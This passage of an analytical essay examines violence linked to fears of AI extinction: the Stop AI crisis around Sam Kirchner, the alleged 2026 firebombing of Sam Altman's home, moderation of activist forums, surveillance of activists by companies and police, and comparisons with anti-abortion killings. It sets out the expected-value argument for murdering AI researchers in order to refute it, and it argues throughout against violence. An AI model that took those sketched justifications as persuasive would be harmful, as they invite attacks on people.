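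Ellen later wrote that he felt responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might go so far, and mentioned friction between himself as an adviser and the local organisers. Kaufmyn regretted that she could not reach Kirchner. Both had seen that he was suffering but missed that his suffering might make him dangerous, which is an easy mistake to make about a friend who has publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times.

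### Arguments over the statement

Stop AI ended its statement with a message to Kirchner. The group wrote "We care about you" and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". It followed this with two slogans, "We will NEVER pause" and "We WILL win."

PauseAI US responded mainly by distancing itself from Stop AI. It condemned violence and threats and said it had not worked with Stop AI since its founding, though it acknowledged the joint protest with Kirchner in 2024. A commenter named Jason made the sharpest criticism of Stop AI's wording, under Matrice Jacobine's post. He thought the slogans were badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared that a co-founder might hurt them, and he insisted that Kirchner's time working on AI "in any capacity has to be over".

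Jason was right about the slogans, which read like a threat in that setting. But the line about coming back was sensible, because a man in hiding who believes he has already lost everything has less reason to hold back. Telling him he can still come back doesn't require giving him his old position. John Sherman, who had hosted Kirchner on his podcast, made a similar public appeal, begging him not to do anything violent and warning that violence would "fail miserably". He also took the episode down.

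Ellen had a different objection. He had asked the organisers to change the statement before publishing it, and they hadn't. He saw the episode as a mental health crisis and wanted people to treat Kirchner with care so that he would not harm himself. He also told AI safety activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027. But in the same posts he accused technologists of wanting to make people expendable and warned that companies were speeding up a mass extinction. Another commenter pointed out that this was a poor way to calm people down.

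### What Stop AI changed

Hall told The Atlantic that the group would put more emphasis on hope for a different future, and he proposed a global general strike. Kaufmyn described a broader message that covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. "We want to be honest about what's at stake here," she told UnHerd, "but we don't want the message to be all doom."

A broader message is likely to attract people who are less desperate, and it gives members smaller goals they might reach. But it won't necessarily make members calmer. Kaufmyn blames corporations that "don't care what happens to people", and anger at billionaires can turn violent too.

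Stop AI dealt with that problem more directly at its last public event of 2025, a "Vigil for Humanity" held at City Hall instead of outside an AI company. Members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including people who work at the companies, whose lives a speaker called "sacred and important too". Reichstadter had written about bullets in developers' heads only 15 months earlier. Busher and colleagues found that the way British animal liberationists saw their opponents affected how willing they were to hurt them.

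Stop AI also stopped depending so heavily on one leader. By February 2026 it had a leadership council, and by April Goldman counted five co-leaders. Sharing the work makes it easier for any of them to rest, and a quarrel with one is less likely to turn into a fight over who owns the group. Members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the organisers in what that movement calls regenerative culture, the habit of looking after one another to prevent burnout. These changes address what went wrong with Kirchner better than a stricter rule against violence would, since he knew the rule and had publicly endorsed it. But a guarded person can hide his despair even from a caring group, and the new arrangements have not yet been through another crisis.

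The group remains committed to civil disobedience. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that in 2026 Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, for blocking OpenAI's gates, and that about 20 members joined her on the steps of City Hall. Valerie Sizemore, one of the co-leaders, told Goldman that the attack on Altman's home had made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

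## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, starting a small fire on top of a metal gate but injuring nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors accuse him of the attack. He held no role in Stop AI or PauseAI, though he had posted on both groups' forums.

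### The charges and the defence

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) summarises the federal complaint. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama came to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the device, and then hit the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair, saying he would burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying a document under his own name. In it he allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. Fortune (2026) quotes the document's reference to "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he emailed a version to his former college the same day.

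If a court accepts that he wrote this document, it will be hard to argue that AI had nothing to do with the attack. But he also allegedly told Altman in the document that surviving would be "a sign from the divine", which fits his lawyers' account that he was seriously ill.

The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The U.S. attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors separately charged him with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder. Hayek (2026) reports in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack* that one count is for Altman and the other for a security guard at the house. Moreno-Gama pleaded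 not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. They could bring 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026).

His public defender, Diamond Ward, has mostly disputed his intent and mental state. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes her accusing prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder". At a bail hearing later in May, she said he had worked at a pizzeria, attended community college and had no criminal record before his mental health declined, and that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and brought a gun, and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously mentally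 ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

By July, Ward was saying that the defendant had been in acute psychosis during the attack. The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a procedure that can replace prosecution with treatment, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

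Weeks of planning do not rule out psychosis. Even if the defendant was psychotic, his fear of AI would still be relevant, because ill people often take their fears from the world around them. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, so for now even the prosecution has little information about his mental state.

It is also not certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. She may have known nothing about the attack. If she did, two people would have planned it together, and the usual picture of a solitary young man radicalised online would be wrong.

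### Two shootings with other possible motives

Days after the fire, a passenger in a vehicle appeared to fire a gun toward Altman's property. Axios mentioned fears of copycat attacks but gave no motive for the shooting. Altman is one of the best-known businessmen in the United States, and someone might shoot at his house for reasons unrelated to AI.

There is better evidence about the shooting in Indianapolis three days before the fire. Somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data centre. Taken at face value, the note expresses a local grievance about a building. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may never have heard of existential risk, and PauseAI could have done little to restrain such a person.

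Of these three attacks in about a week, only the fire has any published link to a fear of extinction.

### Thirty-four messages and a question

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack, when he was around 18, and posted 34 messages over those two years. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators judged one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and took part in none of its campaigns or events.

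He was still posting there in the weeks before the attack, according to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Earlier in 2026 he had asked on Stop AI's forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting once he heard that it would. In an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive.

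Together these look like obvious warnings, but nothing suggests that any one person knew all of them before 10 April. PauseAI's moderators had one ambiguous message, Stop AI's had a question about the rules, and the podcast's hosts had a remark that they might have taken for a sick joke. His parents knew that he had recently begun to have mental health problems.

Stop AI's moderators had the hardest message to interpret. Someone who asks whether talk of violence will get him banned might be planning violence, but he might also want to argue about the ethics of sabotage or to make sure the group he is joining doesn't tolerate threats. Questions about violence are bound to come up in a movement whose members discuss the end of the world every day.

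A suspicious message is weak evidence that its author is dangerous. Suppose a server has 10,000 members, one of whom will attack somebody. Its moderators are extraordinarily perceptive, with a 90% chance of flagging that person and only a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. They would still flag about 100 harmless people, so less than 1% of the people they flagged would be dangerous. Real moderators are unpaid and busy, and would be much less accurate.

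Reporting all hundred of them to the police would be wrong. But moderators can send each of them a friendly private message in a few evenings, and can justify doing so even if they are all harmless.

### What a ban does

Stop AI gave the right answer to Moreno-Gama's question. A forum that lets people debate whom to kill will attract more people who enjoy the debate and drive away those who might have argued for restraint. A ban also shows everyone else where the group stands.

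A ban does little to change a person's beliefs or any plans he may have, and he can easily find another server. In this case, the threat of a ban alone ended the conversation. If nobody at Stop AI asked him why he wanted to know, they missed an opportunity, though it was an easy one to overlook.

PauseAI's warning was a better tool because it corrected him without sending him away. It might have worked even better if a moderator had then talked with him and invited him to meet people in person. We can't know whether he would have accepted, or whether anyone could have talked him out of a plan he held during a psychosis.

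PauseAI banned him after the attack, when he was already in custody, so the ban could only affect the group's reputation. It also nearly did some damage, because PauseAI's standard process for banning a user includes removing their messages, and a moderator had started doing this before others realised that investigators might need them. Removing messages is a poor default for any group that worries about violence, because the users moderators most want to ban are the ones whose messages somebody may later have to read. Moderators should instead hide the messages from the public and keep a copy.

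### Who finds out beforehand

People who plan attacks alone often tell someone, which threat assessment researchers call leakage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone. In 64% of the cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to act.

That figure is encouraging, but it covers only people who turned out to be terrorists. It leaves out those who talk the same way and never do anything, and in a frightened community there may be thousands of them. It also concerns mostly people who knew the attacker well and so could tell whether a remark was out of character. A moderator may have only 33 other messages to compare it with.

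Friends have their own reasons to stay silent. Thomas, Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in Britain for *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017) about what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Most would go to the authorities only after trying to talk to the person themselves or consulting relatives. They worried about what would happen to the person they reported and preferred to report in person rather than ring a hotline.

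Stop AI's organisers behaved much like this with Sam Kirchner, whom they knew well enough to check on every day. Nobody at PauseAI or Stop AI appears to have known Moreno-Gama that well. An online group can't create such friendships by policy, but it can make it easier for a worried member to speak up. It could name two people whom any member can contact privately, and agree in advance to call the police immediately if there is a specific target, a weapon or a date. If the concern is vaguer, the two could talk to the person it's about and compare notes.

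They might also share information with other groups. A PauseAI moderator who had heard about the question on Stop AI's forum would have read the ambiguous message differently. PauseAI and Stop AI do not get on, and sharing every odd remark would amount to a blacklist, but the two groups could agree to share the few cases in which someone has already been warned about violence.

### Is an isolated person more dangerous?

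PauseAI claims that organised peaceful movements make attacks less likely. It has an interest in believing this, but the claim is plausible. The organisers of Redwood Summer and the Clamshell Alliance gave angry people work that was demanding and hurt nobody.

PauseAI and its critics can both cite Moreno-Gama's case. The critics can point out that he spent two years on the server of an organised peaceful movement and, according to his own lawyer, had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures", so he knew there were alternatives to violence. PauseAI can answer that he never came to an event or joined a campaign, and so was isolated in every way that matters. This is a fair point, but if every attacker counts as isolated because he attacked, no attack could be evidence against the claim that attackers are isolated.

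Evidence from other movements is also inconclusive about whether taking part in peaceful protest keeps people from turning to violence. The animal liberation bombers Barry Horne and Gurjeet Aujla worked largely alone, but Lacey Phillabaum had edited Earth First!'s journal before she turned to arson. Taking part evidently doesn't protect everyone, and future arsonists can also meet through a movement.

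There have been far too few attacks to tell whether people who join a peaceful group are less likely to commit one than equally frightened people who do not. Even if joining halved the risk, a study of equal numbers of members and non-members would need about 70 attacks in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers would have to measure something more common, such as approval of violence or willingness to report a threat. If a PauseAI chapter had more applicants than it could train, it could choose at random who started first and survey everyone again after six months. Lower approval of violence among those who had started than among those still waiting would support PauseAI's claim. Higher approval, or approval that rose the longer people stayed, would count against it. Records of members who reported a plan or talked somebody out of one would also help, though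 groups have an incentive to remember their successes.

On present evidence, the claim is more believable for people who march, train and eat together than for people who only read a chat server. A lonely member can read alarming news there every day without meeting anyone who would notice that he had stopped sleeping. PauseAI's own argument therefore gives it reason to worry about people who have been members for two years and have never met another member in person.

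### Praise and condemnation

PauseAI, Stop AI and OpenAI condemned the attack within days. Altman published a photograph of his partner and child, hoping it might discourage another attacker. He accepted that much criticism of AI was reasonable and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Duffy found X users who called the attack "justified" and one who described Moreno-Gama and Mangione as heroes. A handful of posts cannot show how common this view is, and the people who wrote them may have no connection to AI safety. The posts still matter because a few admirers are enough to encourage an unstable person who is thinking about violence. Earth First!'s editors faced a similar problem when Theodore Kaczynski wrote to them. Condemning an attack quickly is one of the few things a movement's leaders can do to counter such admiration.

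Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that such outbursts can make moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. Telling this to a movement that includes desperate people is risky, and the experiments on radical flanks give little reason to expect such a benefit from a firebombing.

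OpenAI's staff disagreed publicly about how to respond. Chris Lehane, the head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full. Wolfe was right to object to the lumping, whether or not warnings of extinction lead to violence. The people best placed to notice the next attacker are probably other people who fear AI, and they are less likely to help a company that treats them as suspects.

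Many people outside this community also resent the AI industry. In Fortune that week, Nolan (2026) described a widening gap between what AI companies think they are building and what the public thinks it is getting.

### Companies and police watch the activists

Violent threats against AI companies were rising by July and leading to real security incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). OpenAI had long encouraged its employees to take off their badges before leaving the office.

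Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has gone beyond physical security. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents. He called this a "pre-crime" approach, a term that none of the Anthropic employees he quotes uses. Common Dreams repeated it in the headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

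Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw, but it had described some of this work itself. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to track worrying behaviour and catch escalation early. In a podcast recorded in 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, one of its security managers said a contractor had warned the company that a protest would start sooner than planned, which gave staff an extra hour to take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to become "proactive and predictive". A 2026 job advertisement sought a specialist to track global threats, including crime, "activism" and attacks by foreign states.

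Much of this is what any company would do if people were threatening to kill its staff. Steering an executive around a demonstration doesn't harm the demonstrators. The job advertisement is harder to defend because it lists protesters alongside terrorists.

The person-of-interest process is hard to judge from outside. According to the Journal, several people involved in incidents that Anthropic reported to the police were already on the company's list. That would be impressive if the list were short, but if it contains thousands of names, nearly everyone on it is harmless, and the company has the same problem as the hypothetical moderators.

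In one case that Anthropic reported to the police, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the San Francisco police but, citing its own policy, would not show them the messages. Police did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Boguslaw treats this as an example of policing people for what they say. But a bystander ought to report a message that names a weapon and a victim, and Anthropic would have looked terrible if it had kept quiet and the man had meant it. Its mistake was to withhold the messages, which left the police to judge a threat they could not read. The law professor Eric Goldman expects companies to report too much as they become more hated, because they could be liable if they stay silent and somebody gets hurt.

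Law enforcement agencies have also been watching opponents of AI. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) summarises an article by Boguslaw, published in WIRED in May, on unpublished memos about "anti-tech violent extremism". The memos came from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where American agencies pool intelligence. A fusion centre in Virginia listed photographing a data centre as suspicious activity. Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer, warned that such reports often describe innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see.

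Broad monitoring could have the same perverse effect as harsh sentences for roadblocks, by making open protest riskier while doing little to find people who tell nobody their plans. It also makes members less willing to come forward. A moderator who thinks reporting one frightening message will put everyone on the server under suspicion has good reason to delete it and say nothing. Companies and police could ease that worry by publishing what gets a person onto their lists, who sees the information, and how someone who has done nothing wrong can be removed.

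## Does believing in extinction commit a person to violence?

PauseAI, Stop AI and nearly every well-known person who fears extinction from AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. Some critics replied that these people could not mean it. If they really thought Altman was about to get everyone killed, the critics said, they would want somebody to stop him by any means. Written out in full, the argument is:

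1. AI companies are building something that will probably kill everyone.
2. People may use force to prevent a mass killing.
3. Attacking the companies or their staff would help to prevent this one.
4. So anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should attack them.

Critics use the argument that believing in extinction commits a person to violence for different purposes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Many were taunts, such as a post asking Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she didn't go and bomb a data centre. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, used the argument against the warnings themselves. Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that Krishnan called the violence "the logical outcome" of the claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds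 It, Everyone Dies*. The essay *Taking political violence seriously* describes a third reaction, from a friend of its author who decided that superintelligence must be impossible. He said that if it were possible, he would want to kill everyone working on it.

The friend is wrong to judge whether AI can kill everyone by whether somebody might respond badly to the idea. The answer depends on facts about AI, which a bad response wouldn't change.

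Many people already accept a weaker version of the warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman himself signed the statement the pollsters used. Thinking that a risk deserves priority is a much weaker belief than expecting to die of it, but if fear of extinction were enough to cause violence, there would be far more violence than there is.

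### What high stakes can justify

Law and ordinary morality let people use force to defend others when the danger is imminent and the force is necessary and no greater than the danger requires. The force should also have a reasonable chance of working. Shooting a gunman in a school meets all of these conditions, but setting fire to an executive's house because his company may build a lethal machine in a few years does not. A believer who expects the machine very soon could argue that the danger is imminent, but would find it much harder to argue that nothing lawful is left to try, or that the machine would go unbuilt without this executive.

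Some people skip the conditions and just count lives. *Taking political violence seriously* rejects their argument that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs the deaths of millions of researchers. There are about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, one murder would be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in eight billion.

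The test is flawed because it seems so easy to pass. Nobody can measure such a tiny change in the probability of extinction, or even tell whether the murder would lower it or raise it. Raising it by one in eight million would mean a thousand deaths in expectation, on top of the victim's. When many frightened people each make a guess this uncertain, the one who most overestimates the benefit of acting is the most likely to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

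### Would an attack slow AI down?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, gave his fullest reply in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after the April attack. He thinks believing in extinction doesn't commit a person to violence, because violence wouldn't prevent it. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, its owners would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. A superintelligence built in Iceland would still kill people in California. Closing one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. Soares makes a similar point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

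Yudkowsky compares an attack to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. *Taking political violence seriously* fairly objects that the analogy is poor, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while AI researchers build AI, and killing some might frighten others into stopping. The man who throws a firebomb at an executive presumably thinks he is delaying AI. Murder has sometimes delayed a project, as the stalled reactors at Lemóniz show. But ETA was attacking a single plant whose staff could not easily be replaced, whereas AI researchers can move to another city or company.

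Yudkowsky is probably right about what one attack could achieve, but he makes delay sound worthless. Someone campaigning for a treaty would welcome six more months to negotiate it. So the case against violence also depends on the harm violence would do to the campaign.

The AI safety researcher David Krueger predicts that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. He thinks it would also lead governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that activists can compete with companies in an argument, but would quickly lose a physical fight against organisations with guards and intelligence services. These are predictions, and nobody has measured the effects. Still, they are better supported than the idea that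 fear would make the industry stop work, since companies can respond to threats by hiring more guards.

*Taking political violence seriously* accuses other writers of avoiding the question of violence on a much larger scale. To succeed, thousands of people would have to strike almost at once, before the companies could protect themselves, and none of them could tell the police. If each of 1,000 conspirators had only a 1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of it staying secret would be about 1 in 23,000. A worldwide ban also needs a great deal of coordination, but its supporters can organise in public and pass smaller laws along the way.

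Yudkowsky also has advice for young people whom strangers goad toward violence online. He says the taunters expect violence to help their own side, because otherwise they would be afraid to encourage it. Some of them are probably just enjoying themselves, but the argument is still useful for an angry 20-year-old to hear.

### What the statistics on nonviolence cover

Yudkowsky also appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Erica Chenoweth began the project believing in the strategic logic of armed resistance, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*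 (2019).

Critics have found several problems. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims* (2025) quotes Ben Case, who points out that the data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle. A campaign whose supporters rioted could therefore count as nonviolent. Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) added nineteenth-century campaigns and others that the original study had left out, which lowered the nonviolent success rate to 48%. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, disagree with much of Anisin's article but think it raises valuable points. Another reanalysis found that the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant and could partly reflect which campaigns were included in the sample.

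Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, though they still attract far more participants than armed ones and suffer fewer deaths per head. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables for their book on the subject, so it is worth checking older figures before quoting them.

A bigger difficulty is that AI activists have a different goal. The campaigns in the data tried to overthrow a government or free a territory, whereas PauseAI wants governments to regulate an industry. Krueger acknowledges this, although he expects nonviolence to matter even more in a policy campaign. The data also compare armed insurgencies with civil resistance movements, and a lone man with a firebomb is neither. The figures could even mislead someone desperate, who might think a 26% chance is excellent if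 the alternative is certain death, when 26% was the success rate of whole insurgencies, which he can't start by himself.

Research on how the public reacts to protest is more relevant. In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments, Orazani and colleagues found that reading about nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest had no clear effect, and the estimate was very slightly below zero. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed this kind of research, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Those levels of confidence seem about right, though some leaders make stronger claims. The evidence gives good reason to expect that violence wouldn't help the cause, but weaker reason to expect that it would do serious damage.

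### If violence did work

Restraint that depends on this evidence could disappear if the evidence changed. Suppose governments merged all advanced AI work into one laboratory with a handful of irreplaceable scientists. Yudkowsky's point about replacing people would no longer hold, and anyone who had rejected murder only because it was useless would lose their reason for rejecting it. The restraint of animal liberationists who held back only for tactical reasons had the same weakness.

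Critics fault AI safety leaders for talking so much about whether violence would work. Mowshowitz replies that leaders discuss effectiveness because people dispute it, while nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. He says political violence would be immoral even if it worked. *Terrorism is bad actually*, by nablatheta, likewise treats the moral objection as obvious before giving other reasons, including that civilisation depends on people settling conflicts with words. PauseAI ranks the moral reason above the strategic one.

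In his April essay, Yudkowsky leaves the moral argument aside on the grounds that some readers would find it unconvincing and the practical argument is enough for everybody. But he had made a moral argument in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people are very good at persuading themselves that the greater good requires something terrible, so a person who knows this about herself should refuse to murder even when her calculations favour it, because they are probably wrong. This is a good argument for people who like to reason from consequences, since they can accept it without giving up that way of reasoning. It also gives them more reason to distrust a case for violence the cleverer it is.

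The leaders do hold moral objections to violence, so the accusation that they would happily kill if it worked is unfair. *Taking political violence seriously* makes the better criticism that a flat condemnation will not satisfy someone who believes violence might save the world. He may already think violence is wrong but have decided that extinction is worse. A friend talking to him in private should be ready to go through the practical argument against violence. A public statement should put the moral objection first, because it will still be true if the industry changes.

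### Governments and vigilantes

Yudkowsky does want one proposal backed by force, a treaty that would put all the specialised chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In a 2023 article for TIME he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents have cited this ever since as a call for violence, often using a made-up quotation about bombing data centres. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, invited anyone who believed that people like him had called for violence to come and argue it, and then debated the question with John Alioto.

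In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." A taxpayer knows that the government will punish her if she doesn't pay, so she avoids punishment by paying. She can't protect herself this way from a stranger who has privately decided that she deserves to die. Supporting taxation doesn't commit anyone to supporting mugging. Laws also go through public debate before they take effect, and voters can get rid of bad ones. For AI, lawful force also has a practical advantage, since only governments could enforce a ban everywhere.

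Some critics remain unpersuaded because force can kill people whether a state or an individual uses it. It is fair to criticise Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike, since a country that never signed the treaty has not agreed to its rules, and bombing its data centre would look more like preventive war than law enforcement. He applies the proposal even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, although he doubts that it would use them in response. A person could reasonably think this policy far too dangerous. But governments would still make the decision openly and have to answer for it, and the policy does not give individuals permission to carry out firebombings.

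Other readers doubted that governments deserve the distinction. One pointed out that Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War because the king was breaking the rules, and that states can be as capricious as any vigilante. That is true of tyrannies, but not of a country in which campaigners can lobby, sue, stand for office and persuade legislators to propose bans. Yudkowsky says that politicians changed a draft law on data centres after he criticised it. Another reader asked what people should do when the authorities refuse to act.

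### People who thought the killing had begun

American opponents of abortion have had to answer a similar question since 1973, when the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*. Many of them believe that every abortion kills a child. In their view, mass killing was already happening rather than merely predicted, and anyone could find the clinics in the phone book.

The argument for violence fits opposition to abortion better than it fits AI. Yudkowsky cites abortion as a cause in which partial success counts, since a state that bans it may have a thousand fewer abortions a year. By the same logic, an opponent of abortion could believe that closing one clinic, or killing one doctor, would save particular children.

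In the 1980s Randall Terry founded Operation Rescue, which told supporters that if they believed abortion was murder, they should act like it. People now say almost the same thing, word for word, to AI activists. But Terry organized mass sit-ins, where participants signed a pledge of nonviolence and sat in front of clinic doors until police carried them away. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, counted more than 11,000 arrests at blockades in 1988 and more than 12,000 in 1989. Arrests then fell steeply as judges imposed injunctions, heavy fines and longer jail terms, though the sit-ins revived for six weeks in Wichita, Kansas, in 1991.

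On 10 March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida, while other activists were protesting there. It was the first murder of an American abortion doctor by an opponent of abortion. The National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion organisation, condemned the killing. Some leaders of clinic blockades were more equivocal. Randall Terry said he grieved for Gunn but also for the children Gunn had killed. Don Treshman of Rescue America called the death unfortunate but added that it would save babies' lives.

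Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, wrote a declaration that any force legitimate in defending a born child is also legitimate in defending an unborn one, and that Griffin deserved acquittal if he had acted to defend unborn children. About thirty people signed it. In July 1994 Hill shot dead another Pensacola doctor, John Britton, and Britton's escort, James Barrett. Some activists then signed a second declaration supporting Hill. The judge would not let him argue that the killings were justified, and Florida executed him in 2003.

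These signatories had accepted every step of the argument in writing, yet most of them are not known to have attacked anyone. Even people who say that killing is justified usually have other reasons not to kill. But by signing, they gave Hill the public agreement of people he respected.

The declarations divided the movement. Flip Benham, who took over Operation Rescue in 1994, opposed them, and activists who refused to condemn the killings formed the American Coalition of Life Activists. This group later published posters naming abortion doctors as criminals, and a jury found that the posters were threats. As with Combat 18 in Britain, the split protected the larger organisation but left the militants in a group where nobody would argue with them.

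The timing gives some support to the idea that restrictions on sit-ins pushed people towards murder. Gunn's murder came after courts had made mass blockades ruinously expensive. In May 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to block a clinic, with up to six months in prison for a first nonviolent offence. In June the Supreme Court upheld a buffer zone around a Florida clinic. Hill killed two people the next month, and in December John Salvi killed two receptionists in Brookline, Massachusetts.

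The longer record doesn't fit this idea well. Bombings and arsons at clinics began in the 1970s, well before Operation Rescue existed. Sit-ins stayed rare after 1994, but murders were rare too. Abortion opponents killed two people in 1998, one in 2009 and three in 2015. The new federal law punished violence as well as obstruction, and clinics got better protection. Losing the sit-ins may have made a few people more desperate for a while, but it did not produce a lasting campaign of killing.

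From 1977 to 2022 the National Abortion Federation counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons. Seven men committed all the murders. Even if only ten million Americans sincerely believed that abortion was murder, which is probably too low, fewer than one in a million of them killed for it. The belief evidently doesn't commit people to violence in practice, although seven men were enough to make doctors wear bulletproof vests.

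Anti-abortion leaders also could not truthfully have said that murder never achieves anything. After Scott Roeder killed the doctor George Tiller in 2009, Tiller's clinic closed and Wichita had no abortion provider until 2013. The movement's greatest victory, the end of *Roe* in 2022, came through elections and court appointments. But someone counting the lives they believed were saved by closing a single clinic could still have concluded that Roeder was right, and only a moral objection to the killing answers that reasoning.

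The leaders in Boston responded best. After the Brookline murders, Cardinal Bernard Law asked Catholics to stop protesting outside clinics for a time. In 1995 three prominent women from each side began meeting in secret, and they described their talks in the Boston Globe in 2001. None of them changed her mind about abortion. But when a Virginia activist who had called the killer, John Salvi, a hero planned a visit, the anti-abortion leaders told him he was not welcome in Massachusetts. They also once warned one of the abortion-rights leaders that she might be in physical danger.

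### Do warnings of extinction drive people to violence?

The women in Boston also argued about words, including whether calling abortion murder encouraged men like Salvi. AI researchers and executives are now having a similar argument. Krishnan wants people who expect extinction to take responsibility for what they have "helped incite". A milder comment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was that the AI safety community isn't to blame for the attacks, but people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification for violence, so preventing radicalisation takes constant effort.

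Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that expecting the end of the world can lead to violence because people who expect it tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary rules. She cites Islamic State and white supremacists who hope to speed up society's collapse. She also links six deaths to the Zizians, a small group on the edge of the rationalist community, though none of these deaths came from an attack on an AI company.

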